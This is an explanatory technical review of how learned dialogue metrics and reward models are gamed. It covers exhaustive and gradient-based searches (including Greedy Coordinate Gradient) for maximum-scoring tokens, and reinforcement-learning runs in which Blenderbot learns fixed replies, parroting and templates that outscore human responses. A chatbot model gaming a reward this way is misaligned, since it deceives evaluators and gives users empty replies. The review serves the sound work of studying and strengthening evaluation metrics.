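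Sai and colleagues looked for a separate response to each conversation. A chatbot developer could use ADEM's formula to find a single sentence for all of them just as cheaply. The average score of a response over many conversations is

mean score = āᵀr̂ − b

where ā is the average of the vectors a. One pass through the stock with ā would find the sentence with the highest average. This may also help explain why "fantastic! how are you?" beat the human response in 87 per cent of conversations. If the reference vectors point in broadly similar directions, part of a is much the same in every conversation, and a sentence that lies far along that direction gets a bonus whatever the context.

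### Whether the formula makes scores cluster

Sai and colleagues argue that the formula narrows ADEM's band of scores, an argument they took from research on knowledge graphs. These are databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Models of these graphs learn vectors for Paris and France and use them to score whether the fact is true. *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022) describes two common designs. An additive model adds a vector for "is the capital of" to the vector for Paris and measures how close the result is to the vector for France. A multiplicative model multiplies the vector for Paris by a matrix and takes the dot product of the result with the vector for France, much as ADEM does with M and N.

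Sai and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar that multiplicative models produce vectors with high conicity, which is the average cosine similarity to the mean vector. ADEM had a conicity of 0.59, and Sai and colleagues concluded that its multiplicative form had made the response vectors more alike and the scores closer together.

This can't be right for ADEM. A knowledge-graph model learns its vectors and its scoring function together, so the function can influence where the vectors end up. But Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM's encoder beforehand, as part of a chatbot that predicts the next utterance, and learned only M and N from the human ratings, so the scoring function couldn't influence where the encoder placed the responses.

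The mathematical argument has a gap as well. Take two responses with scores s₁ and s₂, where s₂ is higher, and let D be the distance between their vectors. A step of length Δ from the lower-scoring vector towards the other raises the score by

Δ(s₂ − s₁) / D

Sai and colleagues argue that a model can increase this rise by making D smaller, which draws the vectors together. But s₂ − s₁ shrinks along with D, because it can never exceed D times the length of a. The rise therefore can't exceed Δ times the length of a, however close the vectors are, and making the score steeper requires a longer a.

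Conicity measures only direction. In the two-number example above, (1, 1) and (2, 2) point in the same direction, so their conicity is 1, but they score 2 and 5.

Lowe and colleagues gave a simpler explanation: training on squared error makes it safest for ADEM to predict scores near the average when its predictions are uncertain. If people rated one response 5 and another 1, and ADEM can't distinguish them, predicting 5 for both gives squared errors of 0 and 16, an average of 8, while predicting 3 for both gives an average of 4.

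ADEM could usually predict human ratings only roughly. When predictions minimise squared error, their standard deviation equals that of the human ratings multiplied by the correlation between predictions and ratings. ADEM's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.436 on its test data, so its scores should vary less than half as much as people's. The responses behind the figure of 0.34 were also all highly rated, so even a perfect metric would have given them scores similar to one another, although much closer to 5.

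Squared error is probably only part of the explanation too. Human ratings in ADEM's test data averaged about 2.7, close to the 2.75 that Sai and colleagues found on other tweets. A model that falls back on the mean rating should therefore average about 2.7 on that test data, but ADEM averaged only about 2.0. One possible reason is that training also penalises large entries in M and N, while α and β stay fixed. If all the entries were zero, every response would score −α/β, whatever ratings people gave it. The penalty therefore pulls scores towards a constant that the developers chose before training. Retraining ADEM without the penalty would show how much it affects the scores.

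The direct evidence from Lowe and colleagues was thin, too. They were explaining low scores in one conversation from a table of examples, and Lowe later disclosed on ML Retrospectives that the table was cherry-picked. Even so, squared error is a better explanation than the multiplicative form, because it concerns something that training could change.

### Scoring every one-token response

Sai and colleagues suggested that a non-linear scorer might suit dialogue better. A response halfway between two good ones would then no longer have to score well, but people could still search for high scores. For example, developers train reward models, which are large non-linear networks, on pairs of responses in which people chose the better one. They then train chatbots to produce responses that the reward models score more highly.

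Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, made an exhaustive search of ten open reward models possible by limiting the response to one token. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, and it can be a word, part of a word, an emoji or a fragment of computer code. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000.

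Most of the highest-scoring answers were sensible. The smallest model, built on Gemma, gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", and a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring answers were more disturbing. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of code, but its second-lowest went to "homosexuals".

The researchers also compared answers to "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever". A few tokens scored highly for both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. "Depends" is a tolerable answer to either question, but a response that scores highly on opposite questions is also a promising candidate for a single response to use everywhere.

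Christian and colleagues found stranger winners when they used a fixed stock of phrases, as Sai and colleagues had done with tweets. They took more than 7,000 items from EloEverything, a website where people vote on which of two things they rank higher, and had models score them as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The website's users had ranked "Universe" first. Their votes are an imperfect standard because the users saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but "Sports bra" seems wrong on any reading of the question.

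The 2026 follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues), extended the search to 54 versions of the question and found that which answers score highest depends partly on the language model a reward model is built on. For the positive versions, Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than Llama-based models did, and words about individual achievement lower.

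They then trained their own reward models from both language models on the same data with the same settings. The difference shrank during training but persisted after 77,000 pairs of responses, and in their experiments it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. An exploratory test with a third language model, Qwen, still showed a gap with that many pairs. So two developers can train on the same human preferences and get reward models with different maxima, which they wouldn't know from the preference data alone.

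### Why exhaustive search stops at short responses

Unlike the other methods, exhaustive search can prove that no response of a given length scores higher. For the smallest model, it shows that no piece of code beats "LOVE" as a one-token answer. But the proof covers only that model, question and length, so the search would have to start again for the next conversation. Longer responses also take far more time to check. With a vocabulary of 256,000, there are about 66 billion two-token responses, which would take 18 hours to check at a million scores per second. Three tokens would take more than 500 years, and ten tokens, about the length of an ordinary reply, allow some 10⁵⁴ combinations.

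The highest score rises sharply when responses can be two or three tokens long, although the winning responses are of much the same kind. To search for responses longer than one token, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that others had developed to find text that gets around a chatbot's safety training. It starts with a string such as "x x x", uses the gradient to find promising token swaps, and repeats this many times. On the smallest model, it found a two-token response made of "LOVE" and the asterisks that mark bold type, which scored 9.05, about twice the score of the best single token. A three-token response with "LIFE" and asterisks scored 9.45. The single-token results gave no reason to expect that formatting could add so much.

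When the researchers dropped "in one word" from the question and searched for longer answers, the results became less like language. One response that scored 9.68 ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Nobody can tell how far this score is from the maximum, because a gradient-guided search can miss higher-scoring responses.

A failed search is even harder to interpret. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the scores given by process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a solution. On competition maths problems, a search with 100 tokens raised a small model's score from 0.237 to 0.954 but lowered a larger model's from 0.658 to 0.437. The larger model may be more robust, or the search may have missed strings that would have raised its score.

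Another limitation of searching a stock is that, even with more computing power, it will hardly ever find a copy of the context, because the text to be copied changes with each conversation. It can find a fixed response, since the same sentence is available every time, but finding the copying strategy requires a search over rules for producing responses. Reinforcement learning can do this by training a chatbot to increase the metric's score. In 2026, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* used reinforcement learning to find nonsense that reward models score extremely highly.

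## Finding a metric's maxima with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. When the system is a chatbot, one change to its weights can alter its responses in every conversation. In 2022, Deriu and colleagues used this method to look for the strategies that learned metrics score highest. Two of the researchers had already found such strategies by accident while trying to build a better chatbot.

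### A failed attempt to improve a chatbot

Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) presented a metric called AutoJudge in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*. They had five dialogue systems talk to themselves, starting from 100 Twitter conversations, and paid people to rate the resulting 5,000 responses. They then trained AutoJudge to predict the ratings using ADEM's formula without the reference response. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.573 with the human ratings, which is respectable given how little the raters agreed.

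The researchers first used AutoJudge to choose among responses proposed by the five systems. This worked, with people rating the resulting dialogues 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single system. The researchers also used AutoJudge's score as the reward for reinforcement learning. Over 80 episodes of training, the total reward rose from 21.74 to 37.41, but the dialogues were often incoherent or completely useless.

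Deriu and Cieliebak think the training data explains the failure. When AutoJudge picked among five systems, it scored only the kind of response it had been trained on. Reinforcement learning could lead the chatbot to produce responses that were missing from the rated data, such as empty ones or the same reply to everything. This explanation is plausible, but their one attempt at a remedy did not support it. Adding artificial bad examples to AutoJudge's training data lowered its correlation with human ratings to 0.50 and made no difference to the reinforcement learning.

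Three years later, Deriu and colleagues used this failure to test metrics by training a chatbot on a metric's score. If the resulting chatbot is obviously bad but scores high, the metric has a weakness. They expected training on a robust metric to improve the chatbot.

### One training run step by step

The policy, meaning the system in training, was Blenderbot, one of the best open-domain chatbots of its time. Each update goes as follows:

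1. Draw a context c at random from a corpus.
2. Let Blenderbot generate a response r.
3. Run the metric on the pair. Its score, R(c, r), is the reward.
4. Adjust a second model, called the critic, so that it predicts rewards more accurately.
5. Work out how far the reward beat the critic's expectation, and change Blenderbot's weights accordingly.

Then the cycle starts again with a new context. Researchers call this an actor-critic method, with the chatbot as the actor. The method needs only the metric's scores, not its gradients, so it works on anything that turns a context and a response into a number.

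The change to the weights in step 5 follows the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = ∇ log π(r | c) · A(c, r)

Here θ stands for Blenderbot's weights, and π(r | c) is the probability that it gives response r in context c. Moving the weights along the gradient of log π makes that response more likely. A is the advantage, which is the metric's score for the response minus the score the critic predicted. If the critic predicted 0.73 and the response scored 0.90, the advantage is 0.17 and the update makes the response more likely, whereas a score of 0.66 would give an advantage of −0.07 and make it less likely. Without the critic, the updates would push up the probability of every response with a positive score, including poor ones, and training would be much noisier.

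(The formula for the advantage that Deriu and colleagues print also counts the reward expected from the next turn. It subtracts the critic's estimate for the very response that Blenderbot gave, so a perfect critic would leave nothing to learn from. The usual definition subtracts the average over all the responses the policy might have given. Since the chatbots clearly did learn, the critic presumably worked more like an estimate of that average.)

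Deriu and colleagues ran this experiment on DailyDialog, PersonaChat and Empathetic Dialogues, a corpus of conversations about emotional experiences. They tested the same six metric variants that they had compared with human ratings. They retrained USR on each corpus and used the other metrics as released.

Each run lasted 15 epochs of 500 updates, which preliminary experiments had shown was enough for Blenderbot to settle on a degenerate strategy. The training contexts came from each corpus's validation set because Blenderbot might already have seen the training set. After every epoch, the researchers measured the average reward on the test set, so a strategy had to work in conversations not used for training. They ran each of the 18 combinations of metric and corpus ten times, expecting slightly different strategies, and kept the run with the highest reward for each combination.

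Keeping the best run is reasonable when looking for a weakness, since an attacker would do the same. But the published results don't show how often a typical run finds a weakness, or whether the other nine runs found the same strategy.

Many developers who train chatbots this way penalise them for drifting away from the original model, but Deriu and colleagues describe no such penalty for Blenderbot. The metric itself was the only part of the reward that could discourage nonsense.

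### Why training can stop short of the best response

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily find the highest score. It can stop at a local maximum, a strategy that scores higher than those close to it but lower than one further away. An invented example with three possible responses to one context shows how this happens.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied a simple policy that stores one number for each response and converts these numbers into probabilities. In each update, the push on a response's number is

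push = probability × (reward − mean reward)

where the mean reward is the average over all responses, weighted by their probabilities. The probability appears in the formula because the policy can learn about a response only when it gives that response, and it rarely gives an improbable one. Suppose the numbers are these:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
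| Ordinary reply | 0.700 | 0.66 | −0.0721 | −0.0505 |
| Stock question | 0.299 | 0.90 | +0.1679 | +0.0502 |
| Copy of the context | 0.001 | 1.00 | +0.2679 | +0.0003 |

The mean reward is 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.299 × 0.90 + 0.001 × 1.00 = 0.7321. The copy's reward exceeds this mean by more than the stock question's does, but the copy's push is only about half a per cent as large because the policy hardly ever produces it.

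As the stock question becomes more likely, the mean reward climbs towards 0.90 and the copy's lead over the mean shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10. The copy's probability also falls, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. With the step size of 2/5 that Mei and colleagues used in their experiments, 7,500 exact updates would raise the stock question's probability to about 99.9 per cent and reduce the copy's to about 1 in 16,000.

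Exact updates would still eventually reach the copy. They use the true mean reward and adjust the probability of every response a little in each step, whether or not the policy has ever tried it. Mei and colleagues proved that such updates always approach the best response, but this can take a long time. In this example it would take roughly two million updates.

Small differences in a policy's starting probabilities can greatly affect how quickly it finds the best action. Mei and colleagues gave three actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and started the worst one at a probability of 0.94. When the best action started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates. When they swapped those two probabilities, the policy moved to the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Chance differences early in a run can therefore determine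 where it ends, which is one reason to repeat a run several times.

Real training relies on samples, which makes a maximum harder to find. If the policy in the table gave one response per update and its probabilities followed the exact path, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of never producing the copy in 7,500 updates. Even producing the copy once would raise its probability by less than a fifth.

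Theory offers some reassurance about sampling. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, showed that with simple sampled updates, no response's probability shrinks faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. This is slow enough for every response to be tried infinitely many times in an endless run. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that the guarantee of finding the best response also holds for any constant step size, provided that no two responses have the same average reward. However, it notes that some more aggressive update rules can settle on a poor response and never try another.

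These guarantees have little bearing on 7,500 updates to a chatbot because they assume a fixed list of responses that the policy can try repeatedly. Blenderbot builds its responses token by token and has far more possible responses than any run has updates. Suppose that copying a turn means choosing twelve tokens in a row to which Blenderbot gives a probability of 0.1 each. It would then produce the copy once in a trillion attempts on average.

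Blenderbot also computes all its responses from the same weights instead of storing a separate number for each, so making one response more likely changes the probabilities of others. With one number per response, a slight slope always leads from the stock question in the table to the copy, so the stock question is not strictly a local maximum, though it acts like one for a developer with a limited number of updates. When responses share weights, true local maxima can exist, with no slope leading out. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes a case where the number of local maxima grows exponentially with the number of actions, for a method that learns from logged data. This is a constructed worst case with a single context and fixed rewards, but it is a reason not to assume that a metric has only a few local maxima.

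In one of Deriu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning missed a higher-scoring strategy. On DailyDialog, the best strategy it found for the masked-language part of USR scored 0.505, while copying the context, which they tested separately, scored 0.811. They kept the best of ten runs, so presumably none of the ten discovered copying. Yet Blenderbot could learn to copy, since it did so on the same corpus when the reward came from USR's retrieval part.

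One possible reason is that a response's retrieval score rises with each topic word it shares with the context, so Blenderbot could approach a full copy gradually, with a higher reward at each step. Under the masked-language score, a bland sentence made of predictable words may have raised the reward sooner, after which the policy was unlikely to try anything else. Deriu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and checking it would require a record of the responses during training.

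### How a run collapses onto one strategy

Deriu and colleagues suggest that poor exploration helps explain why their method finds degenerate strategies. They measured exploration using the language-model loss, which is low when the chatbot gives high probabilities to the words it produces. In one run they plotted, the loss fell from about 4 to about 0.5, while the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92 and the share of identical responses rose from 0 to 0.94. The loss collapsed in all their experiments.

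If the loss is the usual average per token in natural logarithms, a value of 4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2 per cent for each token, and a value of 0.5 to about 61 per cent. The chatbot's words had become much more predictable, but at 61 per cent per token, a particular sentence of twelve tokens would still come up in only about 1 of 400 random draws. The 94 per cent of identical responses is therefore probably due in part to how Blenderbot generates text. A method that looks for the most likely sentence, instead of drawing words at random, will return the same sentence every time once it is slightly more likely than any other.

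The collapse reinforces itself, because a chatbot that assigns higher probability to its preferred words tries fewer alternatives and so gets less feedback that could change its behaviour. In the run that Deriu and colleagues plotted, however, the loss rose again in the middle of training and the share of identical responses dropped, which they interpret as the search for a new strategy. The rise in loss could also be instability, which is common in this kind of training, and one run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

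The share of identical responses is better evidence of gaming than a falling loss. Even with a perfect metric, simple policy-gradient training would make the chatbot very sure of one best response in each context, so the loss would fall. A good chatbot's responses should still differ between conversations.

A developer who wanted a more thorough search could add the entropy bonus that Mei and colleagues analysed, which rewards a policy for spreading its probabilities more evenly across responses. With a bonus of strength τ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^(reward/τ), instead of putting everything on one response. In the example with three responses and τ = 0.1, the probabilities are about 2 per cent for the ordinary reply, 26 per cent for the stock question and 71 per cent for the copy. The bonus also speeds up learning considerably. But it encourages variety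 without regard to which responses are still untested, so it isn't a complete solution, particularly when most of the possible responses are gibberish.

### Recognising the strategy automatically

With 180 runs, each with outputs from 15 epochs, nobody wants to read everything. Deriu and colleagues noticed that the chatbot almost always ended up either copying the context (which they call the parrot), giving one fixed response, or filling a template with words from the context (the pattern). They used four measures over the whole test set to tell these strategies apart:

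- response frequency, the share of conversations that get the same response
- lexical variety, the number of different tokens divided by the total number of tokens in all the responses
- BLEU between the response and its context, averaged over conversations
- Jaccard overlap, the number of different tokens that the response and context have in common, divided by the number of different tokens in the two together, also averaged

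BLEU here compares the response with the context rather than a human reference, so a high value is a sign of copying. Jaccard overlap ignores word order. The context "What did you want to drink?" and the response "I want to drink" share three of their seven distinct words, which gives an overlap of 0.43.

A response frequency above 0.7 meant a fixed response, and the researchers took the most common sentence to represent it. A BLEU value above 0.2 meant a parrot. A pattern required three things together: a response frequency below 0.1, lexical variety below 0.15 and Jaccard overlap above 0.05. In other words, the responses all differ, but they use a small vocabulary and borrow some of it from the context. The researchers then worked out the template by hand. Here are four of the 18 cases:

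| Metric and corpus | Response frequency | Lexical variety | BLEU | Jaccard | Automatic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR masked-language, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | Fixed response |
| USR retrieval, DailyDialog | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 | Parrot |
| USR combined, DailyDialog | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 | Pattern |
| BlenderLM, PersonaChat | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 | Not conclusive |

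The automatic method gave an answer in 13 of the 18 cases (72 per cent). The researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds to fit these results, and at least one case was close: with a BLEU threshold of 0.22, the method would not have recognised the parrot in the table.

The five inconclusive cases were ATT on DailyDialog and PersonaChat, and BlenderLM on all three corpora. After looking at the outputs, Deriu and colleagues classified all five as fixed responses. This is reasonable for ATT. On PersonaChat, for instance, the chatbot repeated the same few tokens in varying order and number, so no single string was common, but it clearly used only one strategy.

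The classification of BlenderLM on PersonaChat as a fixed response is much harder to accept. Its most frequent response came up in only about 1 per cent of conversations, and by the published thresholds the case should have counted as a pattern. In one output that the researchers chose at random, from a conversation about trading in a minivan for a sports car, the chatbot asks what kind of minivan the other person has. That is a reasonable question, even if the chatbot then claims to own a Corvette and a Camaro. The sentence the researchers extracted as the fixed response also scored only 0.25, compared with the chatbot's average of 0.41, so it doesn't represent what the chatbot had learned.

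On Empathetic Dialogues, the trained chatbot averaged a combined USR score of 8.67, while the hand-made template averaged only 7.24. Anyone who judges the metric by the template alone will therefore underestimate how far the chatbot raised its score.

### What a failed search would mean

A successful search is strong evidence because anyone can check it. Once training has produced a stock sentence, a developer can run the metric on that sentence in new conversations and see whether it scores highly. Blenderbot learned such a sentence within 7,500 updates, with no access to the metric's internals and no guidance on what to look for. A developer who trains a chatbot on the same score for legitimate reasons could easily get a similar result by accident, as happened with AutoJudge.

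If the search finds nothing, a developer learns much less. Suppose one run in ten would find a particular weakness in a metric. The chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If only one run in a hundred would find it, the chance is about 90 per cent. These figures assume independent runs, but every run here started from the same chatbot. Any number of such runs could miss a weakness that only a very different starting point would reveal.

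The search also can't show how many weaknesses a metric has, because each run ends at one strategy and leaves no record of the others it might have reached. Deriu and colleagues publish one strategy for each metric and corpus, but there can be more, as the copy that outscored the trained chatbot on DailyDialog shows.

This is a good reason to combine the search with ready-made attacks. A benchmark like that of Vasselli and colleagues, whose attacks include repeated context, tests for copying in every conversation, whether or not a chatbot would have discovered it. Reinforcement learning can then search for strategies that nobody has thought to include, and a developer can add any it finds to the attacks used to test the next metric.

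## The degenerate responses found and their scores

In 13 of the 18 cases that Deriu and colleagues published, training on a metric's score made Blenderbot give the same response in every conversation. In three cases it copied the context, and in two it filled a template with words from the context. Most of these responses scored higher than human ones. The strategy depended more on the metric than on the corpus, probably because the developers had trained their metrics on different examples of bad responses, or on none.

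### Examples of the three strategies

When the reward came from USR's retrieval part on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, the chatbot repeated earlier parts of the conversation. In one DailyDialog conversation, a patient says they felt fine until an hour ago and then doubled over, and the doctor asks about recent exercise. Replying as the patient, the chatbot repeats the patient's earlier words, with "felt" changed to "feel", and then the doctor's question, "have you exercised strenuously or played sports recently". The retrieval part scored this response 0.9986, while human responses averaged 0.928.

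Some chatbots that copied the conversation put a stock opening in front of the copied text. On PersonaChat, with the combined USR score as the reward, the opening was "i've always wanted to". When someone complained about their crowded home, the chatbot responded "i've always wanted to move 25 people and 3 toilets" and went on to copy the rest of the conversation.

Most of the fixed responses were grammatical sentences that would make sense in some conversation. Under MAUDE on DailyDialog, the chatbot responded to everything with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" MAUDE gave this response 0.9901 in a conversation where someone asks Mr Zhang whether his superior has given an answer, and he says they had a meeting about it yesterday. Under USR's retrieval component on PersonaChat, the chatbot learned to respond with a few sentences about loving music, which scored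 0.9997 in a conversation about tea and museum tours.

ATT was the only metric under which the fixed responses were not proper sentences. On PersonaChat, the chatbot produced a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and repeated swear words that began "yea!!! 1!! 2!! 3!!" The response on Empathetic Dialogues was closer to English but had misplaced capitals, as in "I felt SO SO ASHAmed of myself".

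Both patterns came from the combined USR score. On DailyDialog, the template began "i'm not sure if i'd like to" and ended "i'll let you know if i do", with words from the context in between. In a conversation at a cash machine, the chatbot filled the gap with "change my pin to a more convenient number if i like". On Empathetic Dialogues, the template included "i'm sorry to hear that" regardless of the news. One speaker had just given a successful presentation and gained confidence from being well prepared. The chatbot denied having gained any confidence and said it was sorry to hear that. This response scored 9.068, well above the human average of 7.611.

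Deriu and colleagues collected no human ratings for these responses. The strings of swear words and the parrots are clearly bad, but some of the fixed responses are more defensible. Under BlenderLM on Empathetic Dialogues, the most common one was "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" This is a decent reply to anyone who mentions a misfortune, as speakers in that corpus often do. In a PersonaChat example under MAUDE, someone says they are doing really well, and most raters would probably accept the chatbot's reply, which asks what they are up to today and what they like to do in their free time.

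The main fault of such a sentence is that the chatbot uses it everywhere. A metric of the form R(c, r) can't detect this because it scores one response at a time, and neither could a human rater who saw a single conversation. Ratings of the same sentence in many conversations would show how often it fits, and so how often the metric's high score is wrong.

### Scores compared with human responses

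These are the average scores for human responses, Blenderbot before the training, the learned strategy and a plain copy of the context. Deriu and colleagues tested the plain copy separately. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Metric | Corpus | Human | Blenderbot before training | Learned strategy | Plain copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval part | DailyDialog | 0.928 | 0.440 | 0.998 (parrot) | 0.998 |
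| | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.891 | 0.935 | 0.994 (parrot) | 0.996 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.977 (fixed) | 0.925 |
| USR, masked-language part | DailyDialog | 0.409 | 0.426 | 0.505 (fixed) | 0.811 |
| | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.384 | 0.298 | 0.912 (fixed) | 0.885 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.852 (fixed) | 0.794 |
| USR, combined | DailyDialog | 7.904 | 4.951 | 7.091 (pattern) | 9.429 |
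| | Empathetic Dialogues | 7.611 | 7.645 | 7.240 (pattern) | 9.617 |
| | PersonaChat | 7.512 | 6.797 | 7.542 (parrot) | 8.933 |
| ATT | DailyDialog | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed) | 0.0002 |
| | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.731 (fixed) | 0.054 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.813 (fixed) | 0.0001 |
| MAUDE | DailyDialog | 0.898 | 0.664 | 0.985 (fixed) | 0.921 |
| | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.942 | 0.820 | 0.976 (fixed) | 0.935 |
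| | PersonaChat | 0.951 | 0.844 | 0.933 (fixed) | 0.898 |
| BlenderLM | DailyDialog | 0.183 | 0.096 | 0.239 (fixed) | 0.233 |
| | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.264 | 0.087 | 0.333 (fixed) | 0.358 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.250 (fixed) | 0.223 |

The learned strategy beat the human average in 15 of the 18 cases. The exceptions were the two patterns under the combined USR score and MAUDE's fixed response on PersonaChat. Under the combined USR score on PersonaChat, the parrot scored only 0.03 points above the human average on a scale that runs to about 10, which is effectively a tie.

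The chatbots' average scores fell below the human level less often than the scores of the sentences and templates that the researchers extracted from their outputs. The only chatbot to fall below it was the one trained on the combined USR score on DailyDialog, which averaged 7.65 against the human 7.904. Under MAUDE on PersonaChat, the extracted sentence scored 0.933, below the human 0.951, but the chatbot averaged 0.98. On Empathetic Dialogues, the extracted template scored much lower than the chatbot, possibly because it inserts only a single noun from the context, whereas the chatbot copied a whole clause in the example about the presentation.

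ATT's scores are the most extreme in the table, but they are also the weakest evidence. On DailyDialog, its score for gibberish was about 700 times its score for human responses. However, the highest average it gave to human or chatbot responses in that corpus was only 0.0026, and that went to a chatbot built on GPT-2. ATT's developers built it solely to tell human from machine responses and trained it on Reddit, and it evidently can't make that distinction on DailyDialog. On PersonaChat, its scores had a correlation of −0.099 with human ratings.

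Empathetic Dialogues is a better test of ATT. ATT's scores on that dataset had a correlation of 0.385 with human ratings, and it scored human responses well above those of every chatbot that writes its own sentences. But it still scored the sentence about being ashamed six times as high as the average human response.

MAUDE's scores are also hard to interpret because the metric barely separates good responses from bad ones on DailyDialog. Human responses averaged 0.898 and those of a deliberately under-trained chatbot 0.891, although people rated them 1.78 and 0.73 out of 2. The car question's lead of 0.087 is large compared with that gap of 0.007, but it reflects how little MAUDE measures on this corpus more than the quality of the question.

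The results for USR are the most worrying, because its combined score had correlations of 0.56 to 0.59 with human ratings across the three corpora. Deriu and colleagues had also improved the metric before they attacked it. They gave the retrieval part several previous turns instead of one, which raised its correlation on their data from about 0.40 to between 0.52 and 0.61. A developer who trained a chatbot on the retrieval part's score on DailyDialog would have seen its average score climb from 0.440, far below the average for human responses, to 0.99, above it, while the chatbot learned to repeat what people had just said.

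(Beating the human average isn't always a sign of gaming. On Empathetic Dialogues, the GPT-2 chatbot got 8.292 from the combined USR score, also more than people got, with responses that raters found only slightly worse than human ones.)

The human averages on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues are also odd. In the full results, they match those of a BERT-based ranker, a chatbot that selects an existing sentence instead of writing one, to the last printed digit on five of the six metrics. The two differ slightly on BlenderLM and in the human ratings. Deriu and colleagues don't explain the match. If the ranker could choose from a list that included the true response and usually picked it, its averages would be similar to the human ones, but there would probably be small differences on every metric. A mistake in compiling the table is at least as likely.

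This duplication has little effect on the conclusion. In the worst case, the numbers labelled as human are really those of the ranker, whose responses people rated 1.84 and 1.81 on the two corpora, compared with 1.78 and 1.82 for human responses. The degenerate responses would then have beaten responses that people considered just as good as human ones. PersonaChat has no such duplication, and the learned strategy beat the human average there under five of the six metrics.

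### Copying the context

A plain copy of the context, which takes no training to find, scored higher than human responses in 12 of the 18 cases. ATT was the only metric that scored copies below human responses on all three corpora. The other five metrics did so only three times in total, twice for MAUDE and once for USR's retrieval part, where the difference was 0.002.

On DailyDialog, the search under USR's masked-language part had stopped at a local maximum, and the copy scored far above the learned fixed response. On the other two corpora, the learned fixed responses scored higher than a copy under this metric, so neither strategy is always best.

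The gap was much larger in practice for the combined USR score. Deriu and colleagues remark that this score seemed more immune than the others to the strategies their method found. Those strategies do look weak against it, but a plain copy beat human responses by 1.4 to 2.0 points on all three corpora, so the score wasn't robust. The search missed the score's main weakness every time. Even on PersonaChat, where the chatbot did learn to copy, it added an opening and got 7.542 instead of 8.933.

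It is possible to work out where the copy's advantage comes from. The researchers don't print the weights that USR uses to combine its parts, but their averages fit the same formula on all three corpora to within about 0.02:

combined score ≈ 1.09 + 6.15 × retrieval score + 2.73 × masked-language score

A response with a perfect 1 on both parts would score just under 10. The masked-language part accounts for over 70 per cent of the copy's lead on DailyDialog and all of it on PersonaChat, even though the retrieval part has more than twice the weight. On DailyDialog, the copy's masked-language score is 0.402 above the human average, which adds 2.73 × 0.402 = 1.10 points. Its retrieval score is 0.070 above the human average, which adds 6.15 × 0.070 = 0.43 points.

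This happens because human responses score around 0.9 on the retrieval part but only 0.27 to 0.41 on the masked-language part, so a degenerate response has little room to beat them on the first and much more on the second. A weight that works for telling ordinary responses apart can therefore be far too high once a chatbot is optimised to raise its score.

Adding the masked-language part to the retrieval part improved agreement with human ratings only on Empathetic Dialogues. On PersonaChat, the combined score agreed slightly less with human ratings than the retrieval part alone did. It also scored copies well above human responses, while the retrieval part alone scored the two about equally.

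### How training shapes each metric's weakness

Deriu and colleagues don't explain why different metrics led to different strategies. The way each metric was trained suggests an explanation, but most of these explanations are inferences that weren't tested in the same experiments. Khalid and Lee tested other dialogue metrics with altered responses, and named differences in training methods and biases in the data among the main causes of the failures they found.

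BlenderLM and USR's masked-language part are the simplest cases because both measure only how predictable the words are. The masked-language part predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides, so it scores stock phrases highly. On DailyDialog, the highest-scoring sentence was a chain of stock phrases ending in "go out of my way to get to know each other or not". The sentence means almost nothing, but a reader could guess most of its words if they were covered one at a time.

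The winning sentences under this part were 19 to 25 words long, while Vasselli and colleagues counted an average of 7.8 tokens for human responses in their DailyDialog sample. This length is surprising because USR's original formula adds up the logarithms of the word probabilities, so every extra word lowers the total. However, the scores that Deriu and colleagues report lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they averaged over the words or rescaled the total in some similar way. With an average, padding can raise the score. If a response has two surprising words with probabilities of 0.01 each, their geometric average is 0.01. Adding a stock phrase of six words with probabilities of 0.95 each raises the average to 0.30 without improving the response.

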